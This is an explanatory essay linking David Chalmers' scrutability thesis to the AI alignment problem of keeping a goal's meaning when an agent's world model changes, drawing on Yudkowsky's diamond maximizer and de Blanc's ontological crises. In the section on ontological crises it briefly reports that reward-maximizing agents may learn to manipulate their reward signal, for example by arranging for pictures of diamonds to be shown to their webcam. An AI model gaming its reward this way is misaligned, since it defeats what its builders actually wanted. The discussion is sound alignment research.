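# Scrutability of goal concepts from a base description of the world

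## The problem of keeping an AI's goal when its picture of the world changes

A truth is scrutable from a set of basic truths if ideal reasoning could derive it from them. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that all truths are scrutable from a small set of basic ones, so that a perfect reasoner with a full enough description of the world in a few basic terms could work out everything else, including which stones are diamonds and whether it rained in Lisbon last Tuesday. This idea from the philosophy of language and the theory of knowledge also bears on the AI safety problem of giving an AI system a goal that still concerns the same things after the system has replaced its picture of how the world works.

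An AI system that plans ahead needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world is and how it changes. A chess program can use a small, fixed model of pieces, squares and legal moves. A system that acts in the physical world needs a much larger model, and if the system learns, it will revise that model. A model's ontology is the kinds of things and properties it uses to represent the world. Computer scientists use the word this way, but in philosophy, as Rao Pärnpuu points out in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), ontology is the study of the nature of reality itself.

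A goal concept is a concept used to specify what a system should bring about. Pärnpuu's example is a program that analyses gene sequences. Its programmers supply a model of base pairs and the laws they obey, and state the goal in the same terms. The program then incorporates new discoveries in genetics and changes its model of what genes are. The programmers still want it to do the same work, but the new model may no longer contain the terms they used to state the goal.

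People face a similar problem. The usual example, in Pärnpuu's thesis and in LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, is a believer who helps the poor because scripture tells her to, and then loses her faith in God. She may well go on helping them, but she has to find a new basis for that goal in the world as she now sees it. The comparison is loose, because she is free to decide which of her old goals to keep, whereas the builders of an AI system want its goal to persist whatever the system learns.

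### The diamond maximizer

In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem with a goal that seems to leave no room for dispute. The task is to describe a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given practically unlimited computing power. He defined the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as any nucleus bound by the strong force that has six protons and any number of neutrons. He scored a history of the universe by the total time its carbon atoms spend bonded this way, with each atom's time measured along its own path, as in relativity. Yudkowsky first wrote "three other carbon atoms", which describes graphite, and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether it should be four.

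Yudkowsky chose the goal of filling the universe with diamond, which nobody actually wants, to avoid the difficulties that a goal such as happiness raises. People disagree about what "happiness" covers, and a powerful optimizer may find strange cases that fit the wording but miss the intent. A precise goal and unlimited computing power remove most of these difficulties, and any that remain cannot come from the complexity of human values.

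In a technical tutorial on the web forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky imagined programmers who know the physics of about 1910, which included atoms but not nuclear physics. They build a system whose world model consists of atoms. The model represents each atom as a token with a type number (6 for carbon), followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers now need a utility function, a rule that assigns every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. They can easily write one that counts the type-6 tokens whose list holds exactly four other type-6 tokens. Carbon is a primitive in this model. The model does not describe what a carbon atom is made of because, as far as the programmers know, it has no parts.

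To make the case precise, Yudkowsky started from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The hypotheses are arbitrary programs, so even if one predicted a webcam feed perfectly, there would be no general rule for determining from its workings how much diamond there is. Yudkowsky therefore replaced the arbitrary programs with simulated universes of classical atoms, with up to 10^100 particles spread over up to 10^50 light-years. These share one format, so one counting rule works on all of them. He called this agent AIXI-atomic.

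Now the agent runs in our universe, and its experiments begin to reveal nuclear and quantum effects. None of its hypotheses represents such a universe directly. The simplest one that still fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic then tries to increase the amount of diamond in that outer universe. Yudkowsky wrote that it is not obvious what the agent would do, and that there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

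Letting nuclear hypotheses into the agent's stock does not help as long as the utility function stays the same. The function searches a model of protons, neutrons and electrons for type-6 tokens, finds none and returns zero. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) × U(*a*, *h*),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses *h*, P(*h*) is the probability of each, and U(*a*, *h*) is the utility of what *a* would lead to if *h* were true. Suppose the nuclear hypotheses together hold 99.9 per cent of the probability. Since U is zero for all of them whatever the agent does, they add the same amount to the score of every action, namely nothing. The remaining 0.1 per cent, the universes with indivisible carbon atoms, decide every choice. Yudkowsky's way of putting it is that the agent only ever cared about diamonds of fundamental carbon.

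Someone who counts carbon atoms and then learns nuclear physics would normally conclude that a carbon atom was a six-proton nucleus with its electrons all along, and would go on counting the same things. Yudkowsky calls the task of getting an agent to react this way the utility rebinding problem. His Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* described it as open, with no candidate formula. Utility rebinding is the core of the wider problem of ontology identification, which is to have the agent optimize "the same external facts", as a LessWrong summary puts it, while its representation of them changes.

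Rebinding can also involve a moral decision, even when it looks like a technical update. A nucleus of carbon-14 has two more neutrons than one of ordinary carbon-12. A crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond by Yudkowsky's definition, since he allowed any number of neutrons, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have written that clause. Their type-6 token leaves the question open, and any rebinding settles it. For diamonds this hardly matters. Yudkowsky's parallel is someone who values people, thinks of them as unitary things, and then learns that minds depend on brains with many parts, many of which chimpanzees also have. Whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of deserving that kind of concern, then depends on how one redraws the category.

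### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes the general problem. De Blanc treats an agent's goal as a utility function over the states of its ontology. If the agent upgrades or replaces that ontology, the old goal "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology". De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan towards its goal. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by how atoms move. A quantum model may not refer to atoms at all, in which case the agent cannot evaluate any state of the region.

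One solution is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, so that it still applies however the agent's theory of physics changes. AIXI, for example, maximizes the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders want changes in the environment, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Yudkowsky adds that an AIXI that sought pictures of diamonds would arrange for something to hold pictures of diamonds up to its webcam. De Blanc instead proposed mapping the states of the new model back to those of the old, but he called this method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies.

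A crisis of this kind raises three questions that are useful to separate: what the goal word meant, what the system now represents, and how to match the first to the second.

Uncertainty about meaning arises when the programmers do not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They can refer to atoms with six protons, but then they have to say what a proton is, and if they say "quarks", there may be something beneath quarks. Yudkowsky calls this the case of the unknown substrate. The programmers have some grasp of what they mean by "diamond", since they can tell diamonds from glass, but they cannot define it in terms of a final physics, because nobody has one.

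They might instead know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to find it in the mass of numbers inside the system. This problem, the unknown representation, can arise without any scientific discovery. A system may reorganize its model merely to compute faster, and Yudkowsky expected such changes to cause trouble long before new physics did. A realistic system would also not track the world atom by atom. It would represent wings when it designs an aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry, so a goal concept could lose its counterpart in the model at any of several levels.

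Even with both of these, someone has to specify which item in the new model takes the role of the old one. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposed that, by default, an agent that learns X consists of Y should value Y as it valued X. A person who values warmth for its own sake and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles should go on valuing it as particle motion. He offered this as a norm and conceded that a person who stopped valuing warmth after learning this would be just as consistent. The default also fails when the old category grouped different things together, as "heat" does with fireplaces and chili peppers.

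A commenter on the Arbital article argued that the difficulty in the diamond story is an artifact of the toy example, in which programmers write the goal by hand into a fixed ontology. According to the commenter, whatever process taught a system what a programmer is can also find the programmers under a new physical theory, and the system's beliefs about what the word refers to will probably shift along with its beliefs about physics. This is a fair objection to type-6 tokens, since a system that learns its concepts from data doesn't need them. But the commenter assumes that a learned concept will apply correctly to a world the learner did not have in view when it acquired the concept. Scrutability is relevant to whether concepts have correct applications in such worlds, and to what determines those applications.

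### Laplace's demon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect with unlimited powers of analysis that knew all the forces of nature and the positions of all things at a single moment. He wrote that nothing in the future or the past would be uncertain to this intellect, which philosophers call Laplace's demon.

Chalmers keeps Laplace's demon but gives it more knowledge. Under quantum mechanics, the state of the world at one moment may not fix the future, so he gives the demon the whole distribution of matter through space and time. A demon that has never seen colours may still be unable to work out from physics what it is like to see red, and one with a complete map of the universe may not know that today is Tuesday. Chalmers fills these gaps by adding to the base, the set of truths the demon starts from. His own base, PQTI, includes physical truths, truths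 about conscious experience and truths about the reasoner's own place in the world. The base has to stay compact, meaning it uses only a few families of terms and no tricks such as coding the entire state of the world into one number.

A demon inside the world it reasons about also runs into paradoxes. If our world contains no demons, no demon could know that. A demon could also predict its own next act and then do something else. Chalmers avoids these paradoxes by placing the demon outside the world and letting it reason in conditionals, such as "if the basic truths are such and such, then this ring holds a diamond."

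Chalmers further requires that the demon know the conditional a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on experience. For example, we can know without measuring anyone that if Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, then Ana is taller than Carla. But to know that Ana is taller than Ben, someone has to look. On his thesis, the base includes all the information that anyone would need from observation, and the rest can be worked out by reasoning.

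The demon works out the extension of a word such as "diamond", which is the things it applies to. The extension of "chair in this kitchen" might be four particular chairs. If someone carries one into the garden, the extension shrinks to three, although the phrase still means the same thing. This is because an extension depends on the facts as well as on meaning. The extension of a whole sentence is its truth-value, which for "it is raining in Oslo" changes with the weather.

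This is why scrutability looks like an answer to the diamond problem. The programmers of 1910 cannot foresee which physics their system will arrive at, but they do not have to if a basic description of any world settles which things in that world are diamonds. Suppose an ideal reasoner has their concept of diamond and receives a full description of a world with nuclei. The reasoner can work out that people mine hard, clear stones, cut them and call them diamonds, and that these stones are lattices of six-proton nuclei. The reasoner concludes that such lattices are what diamonds are in that world. In a world where the stones are made of something else, the same concept leads to a different verdict, whereas the type-6 token came with no such concept and supplied only a format to match.

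The answer requires scrutability to hold in every world the system might come to believe it inhabits, not only in ours. Chalmers needs a similar generalization when he turns scrutability into a theory of meaning. Philosophers dispute even the narrower question of whether truths about microscopic particles entail ordinary large-scale truths a priori. *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson, 2001) addresses that question in a reply to Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker. Scrutability also mainly concerns what the goal word meant. It gives a standard for judging whether a match between the old goal and the new model is correct, but it does not show where in the system's model to look for one.

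### What the answer needs

No published work appears to apply the scrutability argument to the goals of an AI system. Chalmers developed his thesis for questions about language, knowledge and the mind, while de Blanc and Yudkowsky wrote about utility functions. Pärnpuu did apply the philosophy of science to ontology identification, using tools such as bridge laws, which connect a term of one theory to a term of another. The idea that scrutability could keep an AI's goal steady is an inference from these separate literatures, and it depends on several claims that none of these writers tried to establish together.

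The base description must still work when physics changes. If physicists abandon protons as they abandoned the indivisible atoms of 1910, a description in terms of protons will be no better than one in terms of those atoms. Quantum fields may not be a safer choice, since physicists have worked with them for less than a century. It must also be possible to derive "this is a diamond" from the base by reasoning alone. If the derivation relies on a fact about our world that the base leaves out, its conclusion may be wrong in a world where that fact is false.

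Once the reasoner has all the facts, there has to be a definite answer to whether the concept applies. There may not be one for whether "diamond" applies to carbon-14, and "person" or "harm" could well be even less clear.

Finally, because no Laplacean intellect exists, people or an AI system would have to make the actual judgments, and neither reasons ideally. The system could put hard cases to its programmers, but Yudkowsky pointed out that it must then be able to find them. If it represents them as things made of carbon atoms, it may no longer be able to identify either them or diamonds after it discovers that there are only quantum fields.

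## What a base description of the world contains

In PQTI, P stands for physical truths and Q for truths about conscious experience (Q is short for qualia, the felt qualities of experience). T stands for "that's all", a statement that nothing is missing. I stands for indexical truths, which use words such as "I" and "now". Chalmers included each part because he thought an ideal reasoner could not derive certain truths without it.

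### P: physical truths

When Chalmers and Jackson used PQTI in 2001, P contained only microphysical truths. These are the fundamental truths of physics "in the language of a completed physics" (Chalmers, *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*). In his 2012 book *Constructing the World*, Chalmers added macrophysical truths, which describe objects of any size in the terms of classical physics. Donaldson's 2014 review of the book, also titled *Constructing the World*, gives size, shape and velocity as examples. P also includes laws of nature and some truths about what would happen in other circumstances.

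The macrophysical vocabulary is narrow. It has no word for mud, as deRosset (2015) points out in *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World*. P might include the truth that two kilograms of matter with a certain shape and viscosity are sliding down a slope, and the reasoner would have to work out that the matter is mud.

Philosophers called phenomenalists hoped to do without P. They thought "there is a doorknob in front of me" was shorthand for a long statement about experiences, such as "if I seemed to reach for it, I would feel contact". In *Scrutability and the Aufbau* (2012), the first chapter of his book, Chalmers recounts Roderick Chisholm's 1948 reply. Chisholm argued that, however long the statement is, one can describe circumstances in which it is false even though the doorknob is there. For example, the speaker might be paralysed and have delusions of grasping things without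 ever feeling contact. Chalmers finds it plausible that many physical truths do not follow from truths about experience, so he keeps P.

It is disputed whether microphysical truths would be enough by themselves. Andreas Elpidorou argues that Chalmers and Jackson's best-known argument for deriving ordinary large-scale truths from microphysical truths, together with I and T, does not succeed. Quantum mechanics adds a difficulty, because its basic description of the world may not specify how matter is spread through space. If the base includes macrophysical truths, the derivation can start from the shapes, masses and positions of objects rather than from quantum states, but it still has to reach truths about mud and diamonds.

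### Q: conscious experience

The best-known argument for including Q is a thought experiment that Frank Jackson, Chalmers' co-author in 2001, published in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does, she could not have derived this from the physical facts, however well she reasoned.

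Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything, since someone who really knew all the physical facts would already know how red would look to her. David Lewis held that she gains abilities, such as being able to imagine red, but learns no new truth. If either is right, Q is redundant, but PQTI still works as a base.

Chalmers also uses the gap between P and Q to argue that materialism is false. In *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, he replies to four philosophers who responded to that argument. Scrutability does not depend on whether the argument succeeds. Even if seeing red is a process in the brain, a reasoner who cannot derive from P what seeing red is like will need Q.

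Q contains psychophysical laws as well as truths about particular experiences. These laws connect physical states with conscious ones. For example, a law might specify which brain states go with which pains.

### I: who and when

A shopper could have a perfect map of a shopping centre and still not know where she is on it. Suppose the map shows everyone in the centre, including her, but has no "you are here" marker. To use it, she has to know which figure she is. Normally she could work this out by comparing what she sees with the map. But if the centre has two identical fountains with identical surroundings, and she is standing at one while a woman just like her stands at the other, she can't tell which of the two figures she is. More detail on the map would not help, because it would be the same at both places.

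Time raises the same problem. The demon with a complete map of the universe might not know that today is Tuesday, because its map includes every Tuesday. The part of the base called I fills these gaps with a few truths of the form "I am such-and-such" and "now is such-and-such". Chalmers also allows "this" when it refers to an experience one is having. Neither deRosset nor Donaldson objects to this part of the base.

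### T: that's all

Even with P, Q and I, a reasoner could not derive that there are no ghosts. The base does not mention ghosts, but a description of what exists does not rule out other things. *Total Logic* (2014) gives the similar example of angels, whose absence does not follow from the physical facts.

T closes this gap. In the version deRosset discusses, T is the claim that all positive truths follow a priori from P, Q and I. A truth is positive if adding things to the world could not make it false. For example, "There are at least three swans on the lake" is positive, but the same sentence with "exactly" in place of "at least" is not, because a fourth swan would make it false.

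The reasoner can now rule out ghosts. "There are ghosts" is a positive claim, so if it were true, it would follow from P, Q and I, and the reasoner can see that it does not. This requires the reasoner to know a priori that a claim does *not* follow a priori, which is a substantial assumption about ideal reasoning.

deRosset argues that T fails for some ordinary scientific truths. Suppose that "temperature" means whatever best plays a certain role, such as making thermometers rise and causing sensations of heat. In our world the motion of molecules does this. But suppose there were also an undetected caloric fluid that usually carried the effects of molecular motion and played the role better. Then temperature would be caloric fluid. Adding enough of this fluid to the world would make "temperature is molecular motion" false, so that claim is not positive. Its opposite is not positive either,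 because further additions could make molecular motion the best candidate again. "The tallest person is male" has the same feature, since adding a very tall woman or an even taller man would change its truth-value. T covers only positive claims and their denials, so it does not settle which thing best plays the role.

Chalmers responds that PQTI describes a simple world. deRosset replies that a world with caloric fluid could be fairly simple too, and that the reasoner needs the more specific claim that nothing intervenes between molecular motion and its effects. He allows that another version of T might supply that claim. The objection matters for "diamond" if the word means whatever stuff best plays the diamond role.

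### What keeps the base small

Compactness limits the vocabulary of the base but not the number of truths in it. Chalmers sorts expressions into families that share a subject matter. Words for space and time form one family, and words for experiences form another, even if there are infinitely many of them. Fewer than about ten families would be ideal, twenty would be acceptable, and more than a hundred "would be pushing things". The base should also contain few or no ordinary names or words for natural kinds or artefacts, such as "water", "kangaroo" or "table".

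A limit on families does not exclude every trivial solution. Suppose someone numbers all the sentences of English and writes a decimal whose nth digit is 1 if the nth sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A single mathematical truth, that a certain number equals 0.10110..., then encodes every truth that English can express. Another trick is to list propositions and add "is true" to the true ones. Chalmers excludes both as trivializing mechanisms. He does not define the term but relies on recognizing such tricks case by case.

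The base must also exclude the word whose application the reasoner is trying to derive. If the base included "the sea contains water", deriving that the sea contains water would be trivial. For the same reason, Chalmers, in *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, also excludes close cognates, such as synonyms and near-synonyms. For "water", the permitted description covers how the liquids around us look and behave, what they consist of, where they are and how they relate to the speaker. For "diamond", the excluded terms would include the German "Diamant". A base that already sorted stones into diamonds and other stones would not help a system with a new ontology, because someone would have to sort the stones again in the new terms.

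Chalmers looks for a small base by removing words one at a time, whenever a reasoner could derive the truths containing a word from the remaining truths. He later tries to reduce the physical part of the base further, towards a description of structure. He argues one family of truths at a time, and Leuenberger (2017), in *Scrutability and the Problem of Cross-Family Quantification*, finds a logical gap in this strategy. In a simplified example, a reasoner might be able to derive every truth about shapes and every truth about colours, and so know that there are two round things and two red things, without knowing whether anything is both round and red. If the base contained a unique description of each object, the reasoner could match the shapes with the colours. This is presumably why Leuenberger considers the assumption that the world's fundamental structure lacks certain symmetries, since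 in a symmetrical world two objects may fit all the same descriptions.

### Whether a rich base makes the thesis too easy

PQTI is a generous base, and a philosopher who can add to it whenever a derivation fails may seem to succeed too easily. Polger comes closest to this complaint in *Review of David J. Chalmers' Constructing the World*. He remarks that one can always add truths to the base by making it less compact, so the interesting question is whether a compact base is enough.

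Polger is also uneasy about a step that Chalmers calls frontloading. When a reasoner needs empirical evidence to get from the base to a conclusion, Chalmers advises in his lecture slides to "just put this in the scrutability base". For example, an object's mass does not settle a priori how it will accelerate, but its mass and the laws of gravitation together might. Polger finds this reasoning both enticing and troubling. He doubts that restating a scientific explanation as an a priori conditional would teach us anything more about the world.

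Panu Raatikainen raised a related worry that bridge laws in the base might make the thesis trivial. In *More Thoughts on Constructing the World*, Chalmers (2014) replied that he allows psychophysical laws in his base, but that adding separate laws for water, kangaroos and everything else would make the base no longer compact. Raatikainen answered that the reply was too brief to remove his doubts. Donaldson explains that Chalmers takes the evidence added by frontloading to follow from PQTI already, in which case the base does not really grow. deRosset's temperature example suggests the opposite problem, that PQTI contains too little.

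Chalmers' reply works against adding one law per word, but less well against expanding the base gradually. He lists deep mathematical truths, moral truths and some metaphysical truths as possible hard cases, and one way he handles them is to expand the base, for instance with moral terms. Several such additions would fit within twenty families. Since he leaves "small" vague, it is hard to say what would refute the general claim that *some* compact base exists. The claim about PQTI is easier to refute, because a single truth that PQTI left open would be enough.

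### Diamond, pain and "my user"

Before an AI system can apply a goal concept by deriving its extension from a base, someone has to supply the base. Chalmers did not devise PQTI for this purpose, so the following is an inference from his definitions.

"Diamond" depends mostly on P. Designers cannot supply the microphysical part in full, since nobody has a completed physics, but they can supply many macrophysical truths, such as that a stone has a density of about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre and scratches almost every other mineral. Such measurements would remain usable even if physicists stopped believing in protons. The word also needs I, because people learned it from stones around them. If a distant planet has equally hard, clear stones made from another element, the reasoner has to know which stones speakers of the word have handled. Q may matter a little as well, since people recognize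 diamonds partly by how they look.

Truths about pain depend mostly on Q. P includes nerve signals, cries and written reports of pain, but if Jackson's argument is sound, a reasoner could not derive from these what pain feels like. If "pain" means the feeling itself, it is already one of the phenomenal terms that Q uses, so the reasoner would find truths about pain in the base rather than derive them. Chalmers concedes that his account does not substantively explain what such primitive concepts mean. Scrutability therefore helps designers much less with "pain" than with "diamond". They could try to provide psychophysical laws instead, but nobody knows what these are. A system that had never felt anything might also be in Mary's position, able to predict every report of pain without grasping what the reports are about.

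The concept "my user" requires I. Suppose a data centre runs two identical copies of a model, each talking to a different person. P can include both machines, both people and every keystroke. That information determines which person is using which copy, but to identify its own user, a copy also needs information about which copy it is. Designers can easily supply this by giving each copy a session number and the time. The number helps only if the copy can rely on "I am session 4417", and if an engineer duplicates the session with its records, both copies will rely on the same sentence, which won't distinguish them. P must also include who is at the keyboard, and the concept must specify whether "user" means that person or the account holder.

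All three goals need T when they involve a total or an absence. "There is at least a tonne of diamond" is positive, but "there is exactly a tonne" is not, and neither is "nobody is in pain" or "I have only one user". Software often uses a substitute for T called the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from a database as false. This is reasonable for an airline's list of its flights, because the airline decides what goes on it. But a robot's model of a building is incomplete, so a robot that made the same assumption would conclude that a room is empty because its sensors had not yet found anyone there.

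## How other truths are derived from the base

Chalmers claims that an ideal reasoner could always derive truths about diamonds, pains and users from the base. He gives three versions of this claim. A goal that has to survive a change of physics needs the third, in which the reasoner cannot rely on background experience.

### Three scrutability theses

In the *Introduction* (2012) to *Constructing the World*, Chalmers puts Laplace's idea in terms of what the demon is in a position to know. The demon may never have wondered who will win tomorrow's election, but if it raises the question, it can work out the answer. Chalmers then lets the basic information be any compact class of truths. Each thesis says that there is such a class, call it B, that meets a certain condition for every true proposition *p*:

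- *Inferential Scrutability*: a Laplacean intellect who knew every truth in B would be in a position to know *p*.
- *Conditional Scrutability*: such an intellect would be in a position to know that, if the truths in B obtain, then *p*.
- *A Priori Scrutability*: such an intellect would be in a position to know this conditional a priori.

Under the inferential thesis, the demon knows the truths in B. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the demon has to live in our world or one very like it. It therefore could not know that there are no demons. If the demon studies its own altered world instead, other paradoxes arise. Its mind would have to be as complex as the whole universe while being only one part of it. Some truths would also become false as soon as the demon discovered them. For example, if nobody ever counts the 41 coins in a jar, "The jar holds 41 coins and nobody ever finds out" is true,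 but anyone who found this out would make it false. Chalmers calls such truths Fitchian in his glossary.

The conditional thesis avoids these paradoxes because the demon only has to know what follows if the truths in B hold, and no longer has to know that they do.

But the conditional thesis does not limit what else the demon can rely on. Suppose a jeweller hears that a stone from a shop in her town is clear and has a density of 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre. She correctly says it is a diamond. But colourless topaz is also clear and has almost the same density. The jeweller knows that if a stone from a shop in her town fits this description, it is a diamond, but only because she has learned from experience that none of the shops sells topaz. In another town, the same reasoning could lead her to a false conclusion.

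Under the a priori thesis, the demon can't rely on empirical background beliefs, so B has to contain everything it needs from observation. Designers who want "diamond" to apply correctly in worlds that nobody foresaw need this version of the thesis, because a background belief that is true in our world may be false in those.

A sentence S is a priori scrutable from B if the material conditional "if B, then S" is a priori. The online glossary gives this definition in its lower-case entry for the relation, but its entry for the thesis A Priori Scrutability repeats the entry for Conditional Scrutability word for word, apparently by mistake. A material conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so some are easy to know for irrelevant reasons. Anyone who can see that it is raining knows "if B, then it is raining", whatever B is. For the conditional thesis,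 Chalmers uses a different conditional, which depends on how confident a reasoner should be in S on the supposition that B is true. The a priori thesis can use the material conditional because nobody can know a priori that it is raining.

None of the theses requires definitions. Chalmers and Jackson's example is the word "knowledge". Suppose a woman glances at a station clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and comes to believe, correctly, that it is ten past four. Most people who hear this story judge that she does not know the time. They can reach this verdict from the description even though philosophers have argued for decades about how to define knowledge.

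The steps of a derivation need not be formal logic. Chalmers models a full justification on a mathematical proof, in which each claim rests on others until the chain reaches grounds that need no further support. Heck (2018), in *The Frontloading Argument*, compares this picture with the logician Gottlob Frege's account of proof, but notes that Chalmers seems prepared to allow other legitimate kinds of inference.

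### The Cosmoscope

To argue that a reasoner could reach ordinary truths from the base, Chalmers imagines a machine called the Cosmoscope, which presents the base in a form a person could use. deRosset lists four things it can do. It can draw a map, at any scale, of the matter and energy in any region of space and time. It can give the user an imagined experience that feels just like the experience of any person she picks, at any moment she picks. It can calculate what the laws of nature would bring about from any physical set-up she specifies. And it can tell her where she is and what time it is.

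The argument has two premises:

1. All ordinary truths are scrutable from a Cosmoscope.
2. Whatever is scrutable from a Cosmoscope is scrutable from PQI, which is the base without the "that's all" truth.

It follows that all ordinary truths are scrutable from PQI. These are, roughly, positive truths about the everyday world, although Heck notes that Chalmers also counts "water is H₂O" as one.

deRosset illustrates the first premise with the question whether tomorrow will be hotter than today. A user who knows that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of motion of its molecules can have the machine compare the two averages. A user who does not know this can look up the physicists who discovered it, follow their experiments over their shoulders, and check their reasoning on the machine. She then has all the evidence they had.

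The same method works for anything anyone has ever known. It also works for anything someone could have found out, because the Cosmoscope's user can gather the evidence an investigator would have gathered. Some truths are beyond the reach of any investigator, such as the colour of a pebble that melted in a volcano before there were people. Chalmers argues that the line between the knowable and the unknowable depends on accidents of people's location and abilities, and that an ideal reasoner is free of such limits. The Cosmoscope could show the pebble and the light reflecting off it.

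The second premise is plausible because the machine adds no information to PQI, only a convenient display and computing power, which an ideal reasoner does not need. This holds even for experiences. The machine can make its user feel what someone in pain feels, which reading sentences about pain cannot do, but Chalmers' ideal reasoner can think any thought and so understands every sentence in the base.

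No Cosmoscope exists, so the user's conclusions are conditionals, such as "if the world is as the machine represents it, tomorrow will be hotter." deRosset thinks the thought experiment makes a plausible case for Conditional Scrutability. Heck is less convinced, and thinks Chalmers makes a much stronger argument by eliminating one group of terms after another from a full description.

Even if the Cosmoscope argument succeeds, it does not establish the a priori thesis, because the user brings to the machine what she has already learned from experience, such as handling jewellery and reading thermometers.

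### Suspending beliefs and moving evidence

Chalmers gives two arguments that the jeweller could manage without her empirical beliefs. In the shorter one, she suspends all of them, much as Descartes resolved to doubt whatever he could, and then judges the conditional. If she still finds it compelling, its justification does not depend on those beliefs. For example, if she set aside what she knows about the shops in her town, she could no longer identify a diamond from its clarity and density. But she could identify it if the base also specified how the stone's atoms are arranged, and how the atoms are arranged in the stones from which people learned the word "diamond".

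Chalmers calls this argument "somewhat flat-footed" and spends less than two pages on it. He admits that people may be wrong about what counts as suspending all empirical belief. Heck adds that the two sides disagree about which beliefs are empirical, so a critic can reply that the reasoner is still relying on one. It is even less clear what it would mean for a trained neural network, which has no list of its beliefs, to suspend what it has learned.

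The main argument is frontloading, which made Polger uneasy. The reasoner treats her evidence as a supposition. If she knows M with a justification that rests on evidence E, she can also know that M is true *given* E, with a justification that does not rest on E. In Chalmers' words, the evidence can play its role "just as well by supposing it as by believing it".

The jeweller believed that every clear stone in her town with a density of 3.5 was a diamond. If she moves this belief into the "if" part, the conditional becomes "If this stone is from my town, is clear and has a density of 3.5, and if every such stone in my town is a diamond, then this stone is a diamond." A person who had never seen a gem could know that this conditional is true.

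In this example, the evidence she moved contains the word "diamond", so the new conditional derives one truth about diamonds from another. A base that had to include such evidence for every word would not be compact. To avoid this problem, Chalmers relies on what he calls the Core Knowability Thesis, according to which all knowable ordinary truths are knowable on the basis of core evidence. Core evidence includes what people learn about their own experiences by introspection, and what they perceive of primary qualities, such as shape, position and mass, and secondary qualities, such as colours and sounds. The jeweller learned about the stones in her town by looking at them, weighing them and listening to people, so core evidence should be enough.

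Let M be any truth and C the core evidence. The full argument is then:

1. A reasoner can know "if PQTI, then M" on the basis of C.
2. By frontloading, she can know "if PQTI and C, then M" without relying on C. Since C was all the empirical evidence she relied on, she can know this a priori.
3. "If PQTI, then C" is also a priori. Q already contains the truths about experiences, and P contains those about shapes, positions and masses. Truths about colours and sounds plausibly follow from PQTI as well.
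4. Therefore "if PQTI, then M" is a priori.

Ram Neta and Laura Schroeter published critical comments on the argument in 2014. Chalmers replied to them and to Jason Stanley in *Front Loading and Fregean Sense* (2014). Heck grants the frontloading principle for the sake of argument but attacks the thesis about core evidence.

### Heck's objection

The second step assumes that C was all the empirical evidence the reasoner relied on. Heck points out that the Core Knowability Thesis does not guarantee this. A gem dealer may know that a stone is a diamond from core evidence about the way it sparkles, but only because she has a great deal of background knowledge about other stones. The argument therefore needs a stronger thesis, that all knowable truths are knowable from core evidence *without any background knowledge*.

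With the stronger thesis, Chalmers doesn't need frontloading, which moves evidence into the "if" part of a conditional. If shapes, colours, experiences and the like are enough by themselves to establish every knowable truth, and PQTI settles a priori what the shapes, colours and experiences are, then PQTI settles every knowable truth a priori. Chalmers can then extend the result to unknowable truths in the same way as before.

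He also needs a premise that his opponents would reject. PQTI contains all of microphysics, but core evidence does not include the chemical composition of anything. Someone who doubts that truths about water follow a priori from PQTI is therefore unlikely to grant that they follow a priori from how things look, feel and sound.

Chalmers could use a narrower premise, because his version of the argument applies the thesis only to conditionals of the form "if PQTI, then M". Heck doubts that anyone could defend the narrow premise without also defending the broad one. Moreover, the thesis is plausible because of how humans acquire knowledge, through their senses and introspection. But only a reasoner far beyond human abilities could know a conditional whose first part describes the entire universe, and it is hard to see how facts about human knowledge would apply to such a reasoner.

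Background help can come from a tendency to make certain inferences rather than from a belief. Heck cites work by the psychologist Susan Gelman and others indicating that children prefer natural kinds from a very early age. A natural kind is a group, such as gold or tigers, whose members share an underlying nature. A child needs no evidence that the world contains many natural kinds to make inferences that usually turn out well in such a world. An adult who suspended all her empirical beliefs might still reason this way.

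Chalmers replies that a reasoner could turn any such habit into an explicit premise. If an inference is reliable only because the world is simple, for example, she could add "the world is simple" to her premises and then frontload it. Heck finds this circular. The new premise is another empirical truth, so Chalmers has to show that it follows from the base. His general method is the frontloading argument, which depends on the strong thesis about core evidence, and that thesis already assumes that reasoners can do without such habits.

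Another possible reply is to repeat the procedure. The reasoner could trace her background knowledge to core evidence, then do the same for whatever further background knowledge this required, and continue until she needed none. Heck shows that the process may never end, or may come back to where it started. Suppose a customer wants to know whether a jeweller is reliable about weights. Her labels match the readings on the shop's scales, so if the scales are accurate, she is reliable. She also says that the scales are accurate, so if she is reliable, they are. The customer can see the labels and hear the assurance, but an unreliable jeweller with faulty scales could provide both. In symbols, the two conditionals are

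C₀ ∧ E₁ → E₀ and C₁ ∧ E₀ → E₁.

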